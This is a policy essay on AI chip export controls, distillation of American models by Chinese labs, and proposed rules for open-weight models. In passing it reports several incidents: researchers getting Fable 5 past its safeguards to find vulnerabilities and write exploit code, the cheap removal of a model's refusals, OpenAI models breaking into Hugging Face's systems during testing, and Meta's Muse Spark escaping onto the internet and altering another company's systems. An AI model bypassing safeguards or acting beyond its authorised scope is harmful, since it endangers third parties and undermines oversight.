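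BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. Since 15 January 2026, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it has considered applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received of it.

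| What a company wants to supply | US rule |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips to users in China | Licence; BIS decides case by case |
| Stronger chips, such as Nvidia's leading Blackwell models, to users in China | Licence; BIS normally refuses |
| Either kind to Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Licence; BIS normally refuses |
| Chips for a foreign data centre that rents significant computing to Chinese companies | Licence, since 19 November 2026 |
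| Chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence, since 19 November 2026, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users |
| Weights of a closed model | No specific control, since BIS dropped its 2025 rule |

Under the export controls, a Chinese company may find it easier to get H200s for Beijing than for a subsidiary in Malaysia. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed the licence requirement for such subsidiaries only on 31 May, after an 18-month gap in enforcement that may have let them buy Blackwell chips without licences. Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap.

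The November rule covers renting out computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s. It also applies if the owner bought the chips for other customers and later switched to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

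While BIS was closing that route, it was also making direct sales to China easier. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But approvals don't show how many chips reached China.

### The weights rule that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control exports of models as well as chips. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS would normally have approved exports to 17 partner countries, such as Britain and Japan, and refused exports elsewhere.

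Open-weight models were exempt because US export rules don't cover published technology. The exemption also raised the threshold for closed models. If the largest published model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, even though it was over the written limit.

This is marginal-risk reasoning, since there is little point in guarding a model's weights when anyone can download a better model. But the rule used computing power as a proxy for ability, and a developer can get more ability from less computing power by distilling or training more efficiently. A Chinese company could also have loosened American control over American weights by publishing a big enough model, which would have raised the threshold.

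The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that BIS told its officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

### Two arguments from the same facts

Nvidia and other critics say Chinese progress shows that chip controls don't work. In Taipei in May 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure that had spurred Chinese chip makers on. Anthropic disputed this kind of argument in the February post that accused three Chinese companies of distillation, saying it was a mistake to treat the companies' advances as evidence against controls.

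| Step | Critics of the controls | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Chinese developers advanced quickly despite the controls | They did, or at least appeared to |
| Why | Their engineers learned to do more with less | A significant part came from American models' answers |
| How chips matter | Scarcity sends Chinese buyers to Chinese chip makers, who use the income to improve | Ordinary training and large-scale distillation both need advanced chips |
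| Without controls | American chips would dominate China, and its chip makers would be weaker | Chinese developers would be further ahead |
| Policy | Loosen the controls | Keep the controls and act against distillation |

Distillation and Chinese labs' own research each explain part of China's progress in AI. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts that distillation helped Chinese labs get started on reasoning, but credits DeepSeek's efficiency breakthrough mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He also calls Moonshot AI's work on "swarms" of cooperating agents homegrown.

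Anthropic's point about chips holds for only some kinds of distillation. The teacher model runs on computers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so the student's developer needs chips only for its own training. Training on a token takes roughly as much computing wherever the token came from. Even by the highest estimate of how much MiniMax collected from Claude, training on all of it would add only about 2% to the computing DeepSeek used to pretrain its base model. Chip controls limit distillation mainly because reinforcement learning takes much more computing and every student needs a good base model.

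Anthropic also says in its post that distillation gives competitors powerful abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them, and that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. These claims are in some tension, because the more computing distillation saves, the less a shortage of chips can limit it.

The critics' account of Chinese chip makers is plausible, since a company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from someone else. But Beijing was subsidising chip making before October 2022, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. The two sides are also partly talking about different periods. Controls could slow Chinese AI developers for several years but also help Chinese chip makers grow enough to make the controls useless later.

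### How each side explains any result

When a Chinese company releases an excellent model, both critics and supporters of export controls can explain it in a way that fits their view. If the company used few chips, critics can say its engineers worked around the controls, and supporters can say it copied other models. If it used smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, critics can say the controls are leaky, and supporters can call for better enforcement. If it used Huawei's chips, critics can say the controls created a rival to Nvidia, and supporters can say the model would have come sooner with Nvidia's chips.

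A new Chinese success is therefore weak evidence for either side. Other observations would be more useful:

| Observation | Would favour the critics | Would favour Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts off a source of chips or answers | Chinese progress continues at the same pace | Progress slows, most of all for companies that used that source |
| Computing used to train a leading Chinese model | Little, and without a teacher's answers | A lot, or little only with a teacher's answers |
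| Training on Chinese-made chips | Produces a leading model at a similar cost | Fails or costs far more |
| What Chinese developers say about chips | Shortages hardly affect them | Shortages hold them back |

**Tighter access to chips.** Chinese models kept improving while BIS widened the controls after 2022. But Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries, and some may have bought them there. Progress made on those chips shows that the controls had gaps, but it doesn't show that developers can manage without advanced chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "contestable" claims about whether the earlier rentals were legal, but the companies had the computing power either way.

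A better test will come in February 2027, when the grace period for existing data centres ends. Researchers could then compare Chinese developers that relied on foreign data centres with those that didn't. The comparison would be harder to interpret if sales of H200s into China replaced the lost capacity.

**Tighter access to answers.** Claude Fable 5 is a small example. White House officials said that Moonshot AI had built a platform to copy the model, and US agencies accuse the company of training Kimi K3 on its answers. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, was unavailable from the evening of 12 June to 1 July, and had been on sale for fewer than 20 days in total when Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. The copied answers could have improved the last stages of training, but they can't explain the pretraining and years of work that came before. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale during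 the interruption, so it doesn't show that Moonshot AI could do without Claude.

MiniMax and Z.ai spend far less on computing than Anthropic. That gives them a reason both to copy and to become more efficient, so the spending gap can't distinguish between copying and efficiency as explanations. To do that, researchers would need to know how much computing each model took and which of its training examples came from a teacher model.

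**Chinese-made chips.** There is little public evidence on how well Chinese-made chips can replace export-controlled ones. The publicly available weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 don't show which chips trained them. Developers also have a reason not to disclose this, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break US export law. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the "bleeding-edge chips" a competitive frontier model needs, but this is an opinion. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, which is better evidence that Chinese-made chips are not yet a full substitute.

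**Developers' statements.** DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek later wrote that its V3.2 model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. These statements could encourage Washington to keep the controls, which is a reason to believe them. But they also make DeepSeek's achievements look more impressive and could strengthen its case for state support.

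This evidence suggests that chip shortages have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. It supports part of Anthropic's case, but not the claim that distillation explains their success. It is still unclear whether the controls have strengthened Chinese chip makers, though the return of the H200 may help to answer this. If Chinese companies buy large numbers of H200s and order fewer domestic chips, the controls had probably been protecting China's chip makers.

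### What the speakers gain

Nvidia loses sales when BIS refuses a licence. Fedasiuk reports that in July Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. That advice also suits Nvidia, because it sells chips to run models from any country. An admission from Nvidia that the controls had set Chinese developers back would be much stronger evidence than its complaints about them.

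Huang resigned as chief executive in November. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that his exit heightened concerns about Chinese access to Nvidia's chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. The circumstances of his resignation don't affect whether his argument about controls was right.

Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. It also needs chips, and the January 2026 rule's condition about delays to American orders shows that American and Chinese buyers compete for the same supply. But Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to Chinese-owned companies even outside China, which costs it revenue, though it also makes copying harder. Anthropic's admission that distillation undermines the controls is more useful, because the company is conceding a weakness in a policy it supports.

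Fedasiuk wants the government to be ready to sanction Chinese labs that commit large-scale fraud to get American models' answers. But he says this copying explains less of China's progress than many in Washington would like to believe, and that stopping it would "slow, not stop" the Chinese companies. His case for sanctions would be stronger if copying explained most of that progress.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

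On 12 June 2026 Anthropic became the target of an export control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

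Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension unprecedented. Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power. One legal ground for the order concerned goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

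The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same code.

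This is an argument about marginal risk, and Anthropic badly needed it to succeed. Outsiders could repeat the comparison with Amazon's prompts and code. The same reasoning would defend an open-weight model that adds nothing to what existing tools can do, so Anthropic can't fairly reject it when a competitor uses it. GLM-5.3 is a different case because it performed well above the best earlier open-weight models in government tests.

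In its statement objecting to the order, Anthropic also wrote, against its own interest, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

On 26 June the government partly relaxed the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Bloomberg that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Mayer Brown explains that the exemption covered only Mythos 5, and only for certain trusted partners and their foreign employees. The model with weaker safeguards therefore came back first, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the general public, stayed offline.

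Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, saying that BIS had evaluated the risks the models now presented (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which the company said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had also agreed to conditions, including proactively looking for security problems. Both models became available again on 1 July, although Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

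### What GLM-5.2's release showed

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June. Anthropic had received the order at 5:21 am Beijing time that day, so Z.ai can't have built the model in response. At most, it had a few hours to adjust the launch. Its founder's remark about "high walls" may have been a reply to the order, or just a slogan that suits an open-weight company.

A government has less control over an open-weight model than over a closed one. With one letter, the government cut off hundreds of millions of people from Fable 5 in an evening, which it could not have done with GLM-5.2 once people had downloaded it.

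But the release doesn't show that the order was futile. The government was worried about the hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, and GLM-5.2 didn't have those abilities. In CAISI's tests it was far behind even Mythos Preview, an older model than Mythos 5. Foreign customers also didn't have to switch to a Chinese model, because Anthropic kept selling them Claude Opus 4.8 throughout.

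The sequence can't show that the order worked either. The order lasted 18 days, and nobody has shown that it stopped a foreign intelligence service from doing anything. Usage records could settle the narrower question of whether the order helped Z.ai, by showing how many of Fable 5's foreign users moved to GLM-5.2, how many moved to Opus 4.8, and how many came back in July.

### China's draft controls

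On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas. The draft would not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs, and in that respect it is narrower than the American order of June.

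Like the American rule of January 2025, the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. Such an exemption lets developers escape control by publishing early, but the draft seems to limit this because future open-source exports would still need a licence, though through a simpler procedure. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would stay free to download, but their successors might need Beijing's approval.

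The draft also weakens China's complaint that the United States is using export controls to seek a monopoly, since Beijing wants a similar power over its own technology. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable, but nobody can check this until officials start deciding on applications. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect, and did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

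## Which rules for open weights and distillation fit the danger?

Export controls can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and they don't stop anyone from collecting a model's answers through an ordinary account. Officials, companies and researchers have proposed other rules, but some don't address the danger their supporters describe. For example, keeping Chinese models out of government offices won't stop a criminal from running GLM-5.3.

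| Rule for open weights | Danger it could reduce | Who bears the cost | Who gains | Effect on developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and thresholds before release | Misuse of new abilities | Open-weight developers, especially small ones | Closed companies | Little, unless they want access to the market |
| One review for open and closed models | Misuse and accidents | All developers of strong models | Closed companies already under review | The same |
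| Bans on Chinese models in sensitive systems | Leaks, hidden behaviour, dependence | Agencies, contractors, utilities | American developers | Fewer customers, but no limit on releases |
| Labels showing which model a product contains | Unnoticed dependence | Software sellers | Buyers | Indirect |
| Public money for American open-weight models | Dependence | Taxpayers | American open-weight developers, chip sellers | More competition |
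| Help for defenders | Hacking | Taxpayers, AI companies | Software users, security firms | None needed |

### Brockman's warning and his remedy

In *The Defender's Window*, published about two weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier in hacking. He wrote that the next one, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He gave companies ten steps to take, such as giving their security teams an AI agent, clearing the backlog of known flaws and having the agent write fixes. When he tried this on his own website, ChatGPT found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. He didn't call for any limit on the coming model's release.

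OpenAI sells the tools Brockman recommended, although he said competitors' tools would also do. In early September the company invited 300 security leaders to its headquarters. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, expected Brockman to announce wider access for critical infrastructure there. But Brockman also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its own models, which had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. That admission makes him more believable about hacking in general, but it also makes OpenAI a less reliable judge of its own products. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that in July the company had disbanded the team responsible for such estimates.

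Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue (2026), agreed that defenders need much more help, but wanted it to come from open models as well as APIs. Lambert thought the people most alarmed about open weights were probably wrong to predict unprecedented harm. Yet he expected an open-weight Mythos to bring "an acceleration" rather than a step change, which is nearly what Brockman had forecast. He later cited a report that October's rush of critical vulnerabilities had strained the specialists who respond to break-ins. This fits the forecast, but nobody can tell how much of the rush came from GLM-5.3.

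### Tests and thresholds before release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Riskier models would get a more restricted release, or none. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas NTIA wanted the government to monitor open-weight models and step in only if evidence of danger appeared. Özcan and her colleagues object that one company can freely publish a barely tested model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

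Such a rule fits dangers that no public model yet poses, because it can't remove abilities from models people have already downloaded. The threshold would have to apply to what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. A minimum refusal rate would be nearly worthless. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees reported that it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut refusals by Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

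Even then, a careless test could pass a dangerous model. The Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 was badly configured, and the model would have passed under almost any limit. A strict rule could also fail harmless models, since most of the 37 model families in RAND's review met none of its testing standards. Özcan and colleagues note that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. It would make sense to exempt small models from expensive tests unless a cheap first test raises concern.

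The European Union's AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose a "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Act covers foreign developers who put a model on the European market, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because developers can't monitor an open-weight model after release, the code emphasises safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

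The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that may be too high to catch efficient models. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use per token, so a model like this would reach the threshold only after about 42 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only once it has noticed the danger.

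China may adopt tiers too. In July, FDD (2026), the Washington think tank where Montgomery works, described reports that China's commerce ministry had discussed simple licences for weaker models and closer control of stronger ones. Beijing's draft export controls would also require a licence for future open-source exports. Those licences could slow the spread of dangerous models, but officials trying to keep valuable technology in China might refuse a harmless model and approve a dangerous one that is no longer valuable.

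### The same review for open and closed models

The Trump administration's voluntary safety review for new AI models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. They were resisting suggestions from some officials that the government would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. Few details of the review are public. Bot Mutiny reports that the government refused to give a seven-page framework dated 31 July to an organisation that sued for it.

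MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants them included in the review. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, which is closed, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. A business running version 1.2 could have the same kind of accident even with every safeguard in place, so the way Meta distributes the model is no reason to skip the review.

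The usual objection to putting open-weight and closed models through the same review is that anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards afterward. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by distillation or fine-tuning. This answer is weak, because distillation produces a different model and the developer of a closed model can stop offering fine-tuning. A better answer is that most businesses don't want to remove the safeguards, and that the review could include an extra tampering test for models whose weights will be public.

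MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review. The government could order sites like Hugging Face to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running them. This could work fairly well within the United States for the largest models, since few people own hardware that can run them. It would work badly for small models, which people can share over BitTorrent and run at home. MacCarthy also accepts that American law is hard to enforce on computers abroad. He hopes for an agreement with China and would make access to the American market depend on passing the review. But Airbnb and DoorDash pay Chinese developers nothing for their models, so losing such users would reduce those developers' influence and future business more than their present income.

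### Limits on Chinese models

The administration's clearest decision so far concerns DeepSeek. In an order dated 24 July and published on 20 October, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and remove them from their systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, but agencies can request exceptions and the order does not apply to national security systems.

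The House committees would go much further. Among their 12 recommendations, Smalley lists a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording a model's origin, an "AI bill of materials" and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. The committees also want to share threat information, strengthen defences, punish illicit copying and work with allies. Their report devotes five pages to threat information and defences and one to punishing the copying.

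China's commerce ministry called the order to remove Chinese AI from agencies discriminatory and said it overstretched national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That criticism is easier to answer for a ban on DeepSeek than for a ban on all Chinese models, because CAISI found DeepSeek's R1-0528 much easier to hijack than American models, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack CAISI tried. The case for the wider ban is that tests can't rule out hidden behaviour. That may justify banning Chinese models from a power station, but hardly from a library catalogue.

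An AI bill of materials would list the models inside a product. With one, Anysphere's customers would have known from the start that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot AI model. Requiring such a list would cost little, apply to software from any country and let buyers decide whether to use the product. When someone discovers a flaw in a model, the list would also help companies quickly find out whether they are affected.

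Neither the ban nor the labels would make hacking harder, although the chairmen's foreword also warns about GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits.

### Public money for American open weights

Several politicians want the government to help American companies compete. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans separately urged President Trump to back low-cost American models.

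Subsidizing American open-weight developers fits the danger of dependence well. Businesses in the US and elsewhere could switch from Qwen without losing the benefits of running their own model. Nvidia could sell chips to everyone involved.

But criminals could also use a competitive American model. If taxpayers funded a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, its weights would be just as hard to recall, and its safeguards would probably be about as cheap to remove. The House committees' first group of recommendations could therefore add to the danger the committees describe in their foreword. A funding programme could avoid some of this danger by requiring pre-release tests of how models behave when tampered with, and by paying for models that are good at customer support or office work without special training in hacking.

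### A ban on releases compared with help for defenders

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw. Criminals who have the current open-weight models attack 14% of these organisations in a month. Half of the targets haven't installed the fix, so there are 700 break-ins. The government could ban new American open-weight releases, or it could pay for help that cuts the share without the fix from 50% to 40%.

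| Situation | Share attacked | Share without the fix | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no help for defenders | 14% | 50% | 700 |
| Release of a model no better at hacking | 14% | 50% | 700 |
| Release of a better model | 15% | 50% | 750 |
| Release of a better model, with help | 15% | 40% | 600 |
| Ban, with help | 14% | 40% | 560 |

The ban prevents break-ins only if the American model is better at hacking than those already public. It probably isn't now, because the best American open-weight model is well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure of general ability. If an American model were better, the ban would prevent 50 break-ins a month until a foreign developer published something equally good. Without a ban, help for defenders prevents 140 or 150 a month, depending on the model, and it also works against attackers who use Chinese or closed models. The ban would prevent as many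 as 140 only if the American model would otherwise raise the share attacked from 14% to 16.8%.

The ban also has a drawback that isn't in the table. American companies that want to run their own model would have fewer domestic ones to choose from, so more of them would use models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

The benefit of the money depends on where it goes. Maintainers of open-source software were already slow to patch the flaws that Anthropic's scan had found, so paying for more scanning would have lengthened the queue of unpatched flaws. Paying maintainers to write fixes, and helping hospitals and small firms install them, would shorten it. Companies that sell AI and security products have an interest in a broader definition of defence. Anthropic, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face are among the signatories of OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Anthropic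 and Hugging Face disagree about open weights, so their agreement on this point is some evidence in its favour, but all three companies could sell more products if governments took the advice.

The comparison could have a different result in biology, where defenders can't quickly install a fix. The public tests don't show that current open-weight models give beginners real help in making a biological weapon. If a developer's tests showed that a new model did, withholding its weights would deny attackers help they couldn't get by downloading another model. Limiting a model's release is most useful when no equivalent is public, and it becomes less useful each time another developer catches up.

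### Rules against distillation

Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, because any customer who can read a model's answers can save them as training data. He adds that making American models impossible to distil, if developers could do it, would protect two or three frontier labs and leave everyone else worse off. He would punish industrial-scale fraud instead, and thinks the government already has the legal powers it needs.

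Sharing information about suspicious accounts is the least burdensome measure. A reseller that Anthropic has banned can open accounts with OpenAI the next day unless someone warns OpenAI. The Next Web reported that in April the White House committed the government to passing intelligence about foreign campaigns to American AI companies. Sharing information affects distillers abroad because they have to use American companies' services. It has little effect on honest customers as long as companies check a warning before banning anyone.

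Stricter identity checks would put more of a burden on honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a check flags 95% of those accounts but also 1% of honest ones. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 that belong to distillers and 9,990 that belong to honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be honest. Companies could reduce the harm by checking only customers who buy very large volumes. Distillers could respond by spreading their requests over more accounts, as Anthropic says they already do, or by paying real people to pass the checks.

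On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built models on "theft". He said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. If he meant traces of the American models' wording, these wouldn't prove that anyone opened fraudulent accounts, because a model could also pick them up from web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers.

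In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding over the theft of Google's trade secrets, not over distillation. The case shows that the government can punish companies that benefit from theft. It also shows that charges can fail when a court tests the evidence, and no court has yet examined Anthropic's logs. According to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press report, a judge dismissed the economic espionage charges after the jury had convicted Ding, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing.

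Sanctions would hurt a developer most if they cut it off from foreign customers, investors or cloud services, and would do less if it relies on Chinese money and gives its models away. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and it still released GLM-5.3. Sanctions could also make American companies afraid to host a sanctioned developer's models, so the government would need to say whether using weights that are already public is allowed.

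**New legal claims.** The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill introduced in the House on 15 April, targets the same conduct. Accusers now rely mostly on terms of use and on trade-secret law that courts have hardly applied to distillation. A clearer law would help most if it defined the offence by the deception, such as the use of false identities and hidden resellers, rather than by training on a model's outputs. Otherwise it could threaten academics and ordinary developers, and give closed companies a new way to sue small domestic competitors, while developers in Beijing ignored it.

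China may want something similar. FDD reports that officials there discussed heavier criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, even though the commerce ministry has described distillation as a neutral technique. Both governments might at least agree to oppose copying by deception.

### Tan's opposite proposal

Asked in September what regulators should do about distillation, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said, "I would do nothing." He told TechCrunch that smaller American open-weight developers should be free to distil frontier models too, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). They would pay for access under their own names, without stolen credentials. Tan thinks AI companies overreach when they dictate what customers do with the answers, and notes that these companies trained on other people's work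 without asking. His "nightmare scenario" is that a single company dominates the technology.

Tan's proposal fits the dangers of concentration and dependence, and it would cost taxpayers almost nothing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would bear the cost, because competitors could copy part of their work for a fraction of the price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called instead for a crackdown on distillation. Tan's firm invests in start-ups that would benefit from cheaper models, so he has as clear an interest in the outcome as Amodei does.

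Tan accepts that closed companies need a large enough markup to stay in business, and calls the balance "a tightrope". If copying became too easy, they might spend less on new models or keep their best ones for internal use only, which would make concentration worse. One compromise would be to allow distillation some months after a model's release, once it has earned much of its income.

The proposal would also be hard to confine to the United States. An American developer that distilled a frontier model and published the result would make it available to everyone, including Chinese developers, who could then train on its answers without using fraudulent accounts. If the teacher's answers had improved the student model's hacking ability, defenders would also have less time to prepare. Models distilled under Tan's rule would therefore need the same tests before release as any other open-weight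 model, even if all the copying were legal.
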